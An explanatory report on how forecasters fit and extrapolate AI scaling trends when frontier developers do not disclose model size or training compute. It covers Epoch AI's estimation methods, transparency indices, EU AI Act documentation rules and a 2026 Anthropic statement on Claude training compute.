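# Fitting and extrapolating AI scaling trends when frontier models' size and compute are undisclosed

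## The question and the missing figures

AI scaling trends are the regular patterns by which AI models improve as developers train them with more computation, more data and better methods. Forecasters use these trends to judge what coming models will be able to do. Typically they plot a measure of past models' capability against the computation used to train them, fit a line through the points and extend it. But the companies that build the strongest models have largely stopped publishing how much computation they use for training. How much this matters depends on what the forecaster wants to know, because only some forecasts need that figure.

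### The curve

In its simplest form, the curve that forecasters want is

$$C = a + k \log_{10} F + g\,t$$

Here $C$ is a model's capability score, $F$ is its training compute and $t$ is its release date, in years since a chosen starting point. The intercept $a$ only sets the height of the line. The compute slope $k$ is the gain in score from a tenfold increase in training compute, with algorithms and data held fixed. The last term covers algorithmic progress. Methods and data improve, so each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given score, and a model trained with the same compute scores $g$ points higher than one from the year before. Statisticians call an explanatory variable such as $\log_{10} F$ a regressor.

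Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. For a language model, the total depends mostly on the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments the model processes during training. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of AI models, gives the usual rule of thumb on its methods page, *Estimation*, that compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Readers can therefore estimate a model's training compute if its developer publishes both numbers.

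For the score, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a capability index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one number. On this index, the GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The paper uses the same equation with a natural logarithm, and combines $a$ and $gt$ into a single term that rises over time.

One reason to use the logarithm of compute is that compute varies too widely for an ordinary axis. The smallest model tabulated in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 150 million times as much. The more important reason is that capability seems to depend on ratios of compute. Ho and colleagues found that scores grow roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute,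 so going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP raises scores about as much as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the later step adds ten times as many operations.

The slope is easiest to see within a model family, a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same method and data. OpenAI's GPT-3 family had eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest took about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. Because the models differ in little but scale, differences in their performance reflect scale. A scaling law within a family is a formula fitted to such models.

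Extrapolating from small models can work well for a developer that has all the figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, trying several sizes at each amount of compute to find the best one. Extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta planned to use for its flagship, the fit gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta built a model with 405 billion. Meta also forecast the flagship's score on ARC Challenge, a science test, using a second curve that converts prediction error into accuracy and is based partly on the older Llama 2 models. This forecast extrapolated compute by a factor of 3,800 and was only slightly too low. Someone outside the company who compares models from several developers cannot rely on a fixed training recipe, and has no value of $F$ for many of the models.

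### Three uses of the curve

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how good the best model will be a year from now if present trends continue. Compute at the frontier, that is, for models at or near the highest capability available when they came out, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. Steady multiplication adds a constant amount to the logarithm each year. Call that amount $h$ (for fivefold growth it is 0.7), and the equation collapses to

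$$C = \text{constant} + (kh + g)\,t$$

Only the sum $kh + g$ matters now, and anyone can read it from a chart of scores against release dates. Ho and colleagues did this without compute data and found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

That shortcut fails if compute growth changes, and growth might slow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading developers can expand their compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably still used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To predict the effect of a slowdown, the forecaster needs $k$ on its own, because the yearly gain falls by $k$ times the drop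 in $h$. The forecaster can estimate $k$ from a family of open models if the slope also holds for other companies' models.

Attributing past gains to compute or to algorithms requires even more information. For example, the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to algorithmic progress. Checking this claim requires both $k$ and the actual growth rate of compute among past frontier models, and that growth rate depends on the figures that developers withhold.

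Estimates by Ho and colleagues show how much these uses differ. The researchers measured the slope separately in different families of Meta's Llama models, then took the yearly algorithmic gain to be whatever the compute term left unexplained. The table lists two of their slopes, converted to gains per tenfold increase in compute, and what the equation implies for each.

| Slope taken from | Gain per tenfold compute ($k$) | Yearly algorithmic gain ($g$) | Total yearly gain if compute grows 5× | If it grows 2.5× | If it stops growing |
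|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the choice of slope hardly affects the forecast, because a smaller compute term leaves a larger remainder to attribute to algorithms. If compute grows more slowly, the two forecasts diverge, and with no growth the forecast gain is about 50% larger with the Llama 3.1 slope than with the Llama 2 slope. Algorithms account for a little under half of the yearly gain with the Llama 2 slope and about two-thirds with the Llama 3.1 slope. In Ho and colleagues' central estimates, the compute needed for a given score falls fourfold a year with the Llama 2 slope and twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 slope.

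### What developers publish

In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* could still include a table of parameters, tokens and FLOP for the main model families of OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. Meta published the same figures for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, reporting 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Readers can check the FLOP total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six. Meta also reported how many chips it used and what fraction of their theoretical speed it achieved.

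Nothing comparable exists for most leading closed models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Epoch AI tries to fill the gap with estimates, which vary widely in quality in its mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The table below compares three entries from that list with two models that have published figures.

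| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Origin of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | published |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | published |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | undisclosed | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate, marked speculative |
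| o3 | undisclosed | undisclosed | none | no numerical estimate |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B have the same number in the compute column, but the numbers were obtained differently. Meta counted the operations for Llama, while Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's number from the model's performance, which is what a scaling curve is supposed to predict.

The most systematic check on disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score companies on 100 items of information. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), covers the flagship models of 13 companies as of May 2025. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for the final training run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the nine points for information about compute, and Google, Amazon, Alibaba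 and xAI earned one each. Some companies disclose less than they used to. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The average score across all 100 items fell from 58 to about 41, although part of that drop may come from the stricter items the researchers introduced that year.

The two companies that do disclose are of limited help to a forecaster because their models are small. IBM told Wan and colleagues that the final pretraining run for its Granite 3 8B model cost about $2 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at a few tens of millions of dollars.

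### What the law requires

The European Union requires developers to record the missing figures. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what the technical file for a general-purpose model must contain, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The list includes the number of parameters, the number of data points, the training time and the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations).

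The public cannot see this file. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to keep it up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The Act's *Annex XII* prescribes a separate file for companies that build the model into their own products. Article 53 requires developers to publish only a summary of the content they trained on, which is no substitute for a compute figure.

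The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, according to Commission guidance reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The developer must also notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of being able to foresee reaching it, according to a compliance guide by RiskTemplate (2026). Developers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the documentation rules, according to the same guide. Officials cannot just take the reported numbers on trust. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies* on such models, from the Commission's research centre, discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, whether or not the developer has declared them.

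So European regulators may come to hold a fairly complete set of compute figures while forecasters go on estimating them.

### Where the gaps fall

Wan and colleagues observe that the models thought to use the most compute come from the developers that disclose least. They suggest that companies that invest heavily in compute may see it as a competitive advantage worth concealing. If they are right, whether a figure is missing depends partly on how large it is. This makes any statistical fit harder than if developers withheld figures at random, in which case forecasters could fit the curve to the remaining models and lose little but precision. Later sections deal with the consequences of this pattern.

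Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, nine have compute figures that the group rates as high-precision, and none of those nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight models have no figure at all, and all of them are from OpenAI or Google. They include o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most capable models when the list appeared. Some closed models do have high-precision figures, including xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3, because of public statements about hardware and training time. But it is hard to describe the frontier without OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

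Missing figures can produce a false trend. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which could suggest that models have stopped growing. Stanford HAI warns that this flat line probably understates actual growth, because the frontier developers no longer report parameter counts.

Recent data are also thin because Epoch AI's database of notable models lags some months behind model releases. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) fitted their forecast to data from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because that year's data were likely to be incomplete. The database also favours models that are famous, expensive or state of the art, so small models are under-represented.

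Missing figures matter most to forecasters at the frontier, because extrapolation begins there. Ho and colleagues had enough data to measure the compute slope in only three model families, with four models in each. All three families came from Meta, and their largest model was Llama 3.1 405B. Grok 4 took about 13 times as much compute as that model. Anyone who applies the Llama slope to the next frontier model is therefore assuming that it holds for other companies' methods, and well beyond the range in which anyone outside those companies has measured it. Meta also may not keep supplying such data. Stanford HAI noted that the company released no technical report for Llama 4.

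## How outsiders estimate a model's training compute

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, outsiders have to estimate it, in FLOP, from other evidence. They may know the model's size and the amount of training data, or which chips the developer used and for how long, or roughly what the training run cost. If they know none of these, they can work backwards from the model's benchmark scores. The likely errors of these methods differ in size and sometimes in direction.

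### Counting operations

The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token follows from how a network learns. Passing one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two FLOP. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost of the forward pass. The total is

$$F \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed, counting repeats if the developer goes over the same data more than once. Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only part of the network. For these, $N$ covers only the parameters active for a given token. Epoch AI prefers this route whenever both inputs are available, because estimates from hardware usually need a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

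An open Swiss language model provides a check on the rule. According to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the developers trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers counted 6.74 × 10²⁴, only 7% more. The difference may come from operations the rule leaves out, such as those that compare tokens with one another.

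So the formula is accurate if the inputs are. For closed models they are often guesses. An estimator who has only a rough idea of the parameter count (from the model's price or speed, say) may assume that the developer used some typical number of tokens per parameter, $r$. Then $D = rN$ and

$$F \approx 6rN^2$$

The compute estimate now depends on the square of the parameter count, so if the guess for $N$ is 50% too high, the estimate is 125% too high even if $r$ is correct.

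### Chips and time

The second route multiplies the number of chips $n$ by the running time $T$ in seconds, the peak speed $P$ of each chip in FLOP per second, and the utilisation $U$:

$$F = n \times T \times P \times U$$

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training job achieves. As *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) explains, they fall short of it because of limited memory bandwidth, network delays and software overhead. Meta's Llama 3.1 run reached 38% to 43% on Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as the typical range for large runs.

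Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. That chip can do 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

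OpenAI stated neither the utilisation nor the number format. The format can matter more than the utilisation, because chips work faster on less precise numbers and Epoch AI counts each operation equally at any precision. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports one week of training on one V100 chip but does not give the precision or say whether the training used the chip's specialised matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that this omission alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

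Lost time can also cause large errors, as *Apertus* shows. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours. At a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP per second per chip, the developers' total of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP implies a utilisation of about 32%. But those hours exclude failures, downtime and early performance problems. Allowing for overheads, the developers estimate that such a run realistically takes 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and days, and assumed 40% utilisation, would estimate 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the true figure.

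With closed models even the number of chips is uncertain. For GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and the run at 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the low values together give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high values 5.6 × 10²⁶. (Each pair runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it would be unusual for both to sit at the same end.)

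### Reported cost

Sometimes a developer says what a run cost. Dividing the cost $B$ by the price $p$ of renting a chip for an hour gives chip-hours, and the rest is the hardware formula again:

$$F = \frac{B}{p} \times 3600 \times P \times U$$

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, with $2 as the general industry price. At $2 per hour and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

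Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its list gives a single value of 3.4 × 10²⁵, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. At the $2 rate, the range corresponds to roughly $15 million to $140 million, and the listed value to about $48 million. The dollar range is wider than "a few tens of millions" suggests, so Epoch AI either read the phrase loosely, allowed for a wide spread in prices and utilisation, or did both.

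It is often unclear what a reported training cost covers. The compute estimate is too high if the cost includes salaries, failed runs or preliminary experiments, and too low if the developer owns its chips and pays less per hour than the rental price.

### Working back from benchmark scores

When Epoch AI has no usable information about a model's data, hardware or cost, it estimates the model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. Filling in a missing value from other data in this way is called imputation.

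1. For each benchmark, collect the scores of models whose training compute is known, and fit a sigmoid to them. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%.
2. Take the undisclosed model's score on that benchmark and read the curve backwards, to find how much compute would produce that score.
3. Repeat this for every benchmark with a score, and take the median of the answers, so that one odd result does little harm.

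One way to write the curve for benchmark $b$ is

$$s_b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_b + \beta_b \log_{10} F)}}$$

where $s_b$ is the score as a fraction and the fit sets $\alpha_b$ and $\beta_b$. Solved for compute, it becomes

$$\log_{10} \hat F_b = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{s_b}{1 - s_b}\right) - \alpha_b}{\beta_b}$$

On a hypothetical benchmark, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP score 50% and models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP score 73%, so $\beta_b$ is 1. The estimate for a model with undisclosed compute that scores 82% would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Near the middle of the curve, a score of 51% instead of 50% raises the estimate by only 10%. Near the top, a score of 96% instead of 95% raises it by about 70%, although a one-point difference is easily within the noise of many tests. Benchmarks that the best models have almost solved are therefore of little use for estimating those models' compute.

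Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, removing each from the data in turn and estimating its compute from the rest. It also removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Held out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
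| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. This is quite good for a method that uses no information about how the developer trained the model. But all these models have published figures and come from just three developers, and Epoch AI needs the method for models from other companies. Five of the seven estimates are too high, which may suggest a bias, but seven are far too few to establish one, especially as the 405B model appears twice.

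There is a stronger reason to expect overestimates. The curve gives the compute that the reference models would have needed to reach the score. If the undisclosed model came out later and its developer had better methods, it needed less. In the notation of the first section, a model released $\Delta$ years after comparable reference models gets an estimate that is too high by

$$\log_{10} \frac{\hat F}{F} = \frac{g\,\Delta}{k}$$

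For a gap of one year, this is the yearly saving from algorithmic progress, which Ho and colleagues estimate to be fourfold with the Llama 2 slope and twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 slope. Both estimates are larger than the average error in the test.

Epoch AI restricted the reference models to those at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family, because the closed models it wanted to estimate were probably more efficient than Llama 3. It gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, explaining that imputation would probably overstate the model's compute because Google had released it later than the others. Efficiency varies by developer as well as by year. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

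Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which uses much more computation per question. This raises their scores without a matching rise in training compute, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would greatly overestimate the compute used to train them. This is why o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have no figure on the mid-2025 list.

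The method can also underestimate compute. The same list puts GPT-4.5, OpenAI's biggest run, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in a group of entries that appear to come from benchmark scores. That is about half the lowest estimate from hardware evidence and about a ninth of the highest. One possible reason is that OpenAI gained less capability per operation in that run than the developers of the reference models did in theirs.

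Epoch AI advises leaving imputed values out of any analysis of how benchmark scores depend on compute, since such values already assume an answer.

### How much error to allow for

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence classes, each representing a 90% interval around the recorded value. The last column below converts the interval into a standard deviation on the log scale, assuming errors are normally distributed on that scale.

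| Class | 90% interval | Typical basis | Standard deviation of log₁₀ compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of about 3 | published figures, or hardware details with only the utilisation missing | 0.3 |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | some further detail is ambiguous, as with MedBERT | 0.6 |
| Speculative | within a factor of about 31 | plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 0.9 |

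The speculative class is so wide that, on this reading, the training compute of Claude Opus 4, estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could be anywhere between 5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁷. The label describes only the most uncertain of up to three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a model with a good compute figure and a poor guess at its dataset size gets the worse label. Assigning a class also takes judgment. Epoch AI's methods page gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because the figure is based on secondhand reports, but the mid-2025 list rates the same model "low-precision", one step above speculative.

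With this much uncertainty, outsiders can't always tell whether a model is above a legal threshold. Epoch AI believed that 33 models were above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and it named another 22 that were probably below it but might not be.

The estimates also depend on one another, so if Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is wrong, several others are probably wrong in the same direction. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, so Epoch AI started from its own GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and got 8.4 × 10²⁴. It then raised the figure to 1.0 × 10²⁵, the number Inflection AI had published for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed that earlier model. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 relies on a longer chain of comparisons. Epoch AI thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably similar to GPT-4, that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of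 it, and that Opus 4, being larger, could be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. It concluded that the run probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and listed a figure towards the top of that range.

### What the developer could have afforded

A developer's total computing capacity puts an upper limit on the compute it can use in one training run. Outsiders often know more about that capacity than about any particular model, because investors and journalists follow spending closely.

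Based on press reports of documents shown to investors, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, this would have bought roughly 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. As an upper limit on GPT-4.5's training compute, this figure rules out very little, because the highest hardware estimate for the model is less than a sixth of it and the lowest is about one-thirtieth.

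R&D compute spending is only a loose guide to a model's training compute, because most of the money goes to experiments and other development work rather than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their finances when they went public. Epoch AI matched each company's reported compute costs to the models it released one quarter later, since firms pay for the work months before a launch. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, a publication on AI, that companies use a lot of their compute on experiments to find out which training recipes work best.

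The gap may be even wider at Anthropic. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the same assumed price and utilisation, that would pay for about seventy runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, though the total presumably includes the cost of serving customers. With a breakdown of spending, outsiders could lower the ceiling on training compute. Compute allocation is one of three measures Anthropic has begun to share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

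Hardware capacity can also roughly suggest a minimum for training compute. Epoch AI gave no figure for GPT-4.1, but judged that OpenAI had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, partly because the company had more hardware by the time it released the model. This argument is weaker than the one for a maximum, because a company with more chips can still train a smaller model.

### What counts as training compute

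In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, its August 2025 flagship, with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Every earlier GPT model had probably used more compute than the one before.

Epoch AI's explanation depends on the difference between pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers refine it, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that led to good results. Until recently, most language models got about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. Then, around September 2024, developers found ways to get better performance from additional post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let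 a developer match earlier performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches what used to take $200 million plus $2 million.

Epoch AI's claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 refers only to the final training run. Epoch thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

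Reinforcement learning once used so little compute that outsiders could ignore it. Epoch AI put it at between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute for OpenAI's early reasoning models, and omitting even 30% causes a smaller error than imputation typically does. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up such post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months, so Epoch AI did not expect the rate to last much more than a year. The usual formula also fits this stage badly, because a model generating its own practice answers runs only the forward pass, at about two FLOP per parameter per token. Outsiders rarely know how many answers it generated.

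Distillation and synthetic data raise a different problem, because part of the computation happens in another model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Synthetic data is text that a model generated for use in training. Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller one's, and leaves the question open. Including it could make the total many times larger, and if one large model helped to train five small ones, estimators would have to decide how to divide its compute among them. The question does not arise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Amodei said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training in any way.

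Developers also reuse base models, building several releases on one pretraining run or continuing to train an older model on new data. Epoch AI includes the pretraining of any base model in the total and records later fine-tuning separately. Other researchers count different stages, sometimes for different models in the same chart. *Limite 1B* (2026) counts pretraining, distillation and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) for its own small model, but not reinforcement learning. For one competing model it counts only a middle stage of 1 trillion tokens, and for another only the stage that taught the model to code. The paper discloses these choices, but anyone who copied the points into a database without the notes would be mixing totals that cover different stages of training.

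### Anthropic's correction

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay that gave outsiders a rare chance to compare their estimates with a developer's own account. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he attributed this to algorithms improving so fast that the size of a run now indicates capability much less well than pretraining loss does. Kaplan thought it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. In this account, compute still matters a great deal, but much of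 it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

The statement gives a useful upper limit for "most" models but no figure for any particular one, and the strongest models may be among the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, made that point in a discussion thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), and thought that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could well have exceeded that limit. The statement also supports a position Anthropic already held. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models, and the company has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026.

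Kaplan did not say which estimates were too high or what caused the errors, so what follows is inferred from how the estimation methods work.

A likely source of error in compute estimates is the assumption, made before any formula is applied, that the best models come from the largest training runs. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over two and a half years. Yet Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. An estimator who placed each new leading model on the trend for the largest runs would have greatly overestimated compute.

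Imputation would produce the same kind of bias whenever the reference models are older or less efficient than the model in question. If Anthropic's methods improved as fast as Kaplan suggests, the error could be severe, and heavier reinforcement learning would add to it.

Counting can go wrong because its inputs are guesses. Nesov had put Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which the formula turns into 7 × 10²⁵. These two modest changes cut the estimate to about a quarter, which shows that an estimate based on plausible assumptions can easily be off by a factor of four. Nesov chose the new values to fit the statement, so they do not confirm it.

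Hardware estimates are too high if outsiders count downtime as training time or assume that a whole cluster worked on one model. Estimates based on reported cost seem the least suspect in this respect. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's remarks about cost, and that estimate was already well under 10²⁶ FLOP.

Different definitions probably explain little of the gap. According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so outsiders who left those stages out should have estimated too low. Including the compute used for experiments or for generating synthetic data would raise an estimate, but Epoch AI, at least, counts only the final run.

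Dividing every estimate by the same factor would be a mistake. Kaplan's remark concerns Claude models, and the likely errors depend on the estimation method and the developer. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's listed figure looked too low compared with the hardware evidence.

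## Estimating model size from price, speed and factual knowledge

Calculating the number of operations in a training run requires a parameter count, which outsiders also have to estimate for most leading closed models. They can base the estimate on the model's price, its output speed, and how many obscure facts it can recall. Price and speed depend mainly on a different measure of size than factual recall does.

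### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Its total parameters are all the values learned in training, and its active parameters are those used to process a given token. The two counts are the same in a dense model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, but can differ greatly in a mixture-of-experts model. According to *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2*, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, has 753 billion total and about 40 billion active.

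Experts that the router skips add no arithmetic, so the cost of serving a token depends mostly on the active parameters. Facts are spread across all the experts, so the number of facts a model can store depends on its total parameters. For example, the parameters that encode a museum's founding year may be inactive for nearly every token but are still available when someone asks about it.

The division is imperfect because the developer needs enough memory to hold every expert, and a server that handles many users at once reads most of the experts anyway, since different tokens need different ones.

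### Price and speed

To generate a token, the chips must at least read the active parameters from memory. If the chips can together read $W$ bytes per second, each parameter takes up $b$ bytes, and one user receives $v$ tokens per second, then

$$N_{\text{active}} \le \frac{W}{b\,v}$$

Suppose a closed model produces 80 tokens per second on a server with eight H100 chips, which can together read about 27 trillion bytes per second. The server can read about 335 billion bytes per token, so at one byte per parameter the model has at most 335 billion active parameters.

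The price of input tokens gives another upper limit on active parameters. Chips process a prompt's tokens in parallel, so the main constraint is usually arithmetic, at about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. Suppose the same model costs $5 per million input tokens. At the previous section's rate of 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $5 buys 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP for each token, enough for 1.75 trillion active parameters. If chips account for only 30% of the price and the rest is margin, the limit falls to about 525 billion. If the developer also uses 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on these chips, the limit rises to just over a trillion.

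The limit from speed is just as loose, for several reasons:

- Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. Half a byte per parameter doubles the limit.
- In speculative decoding, a cheap draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. If it accepts three tokens per pass, the limit triples. Together with half-byte parameters, this raises 335 billion to 2 trillion.
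- Batching lets one reading of the parameters serve many users. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow the output for each user, so a developer can sell the same model as a cheap, slow service or an expensive, fast one.
- The hardware is usually unknown. A rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips has about 20 times the bandwidth of the eight-chip server.

A model's price constrains the ratio of its size to its utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach when serving customers. An outsider who doesn't know the utilisation therefore can't get the size from the price. Vladimir Nesov's original estimate of 650 billion active parameters for Anthropic's Opus 4 series fitted the company's likely profit margins if utilisation was 60% to 70%. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov reckoned that a model half that size would fit the margins at about 30%, and suggested a revised figure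 of 450 billion at perhaps 40%. Dividing size by utilisation gives roughly one trillion in all three cases.

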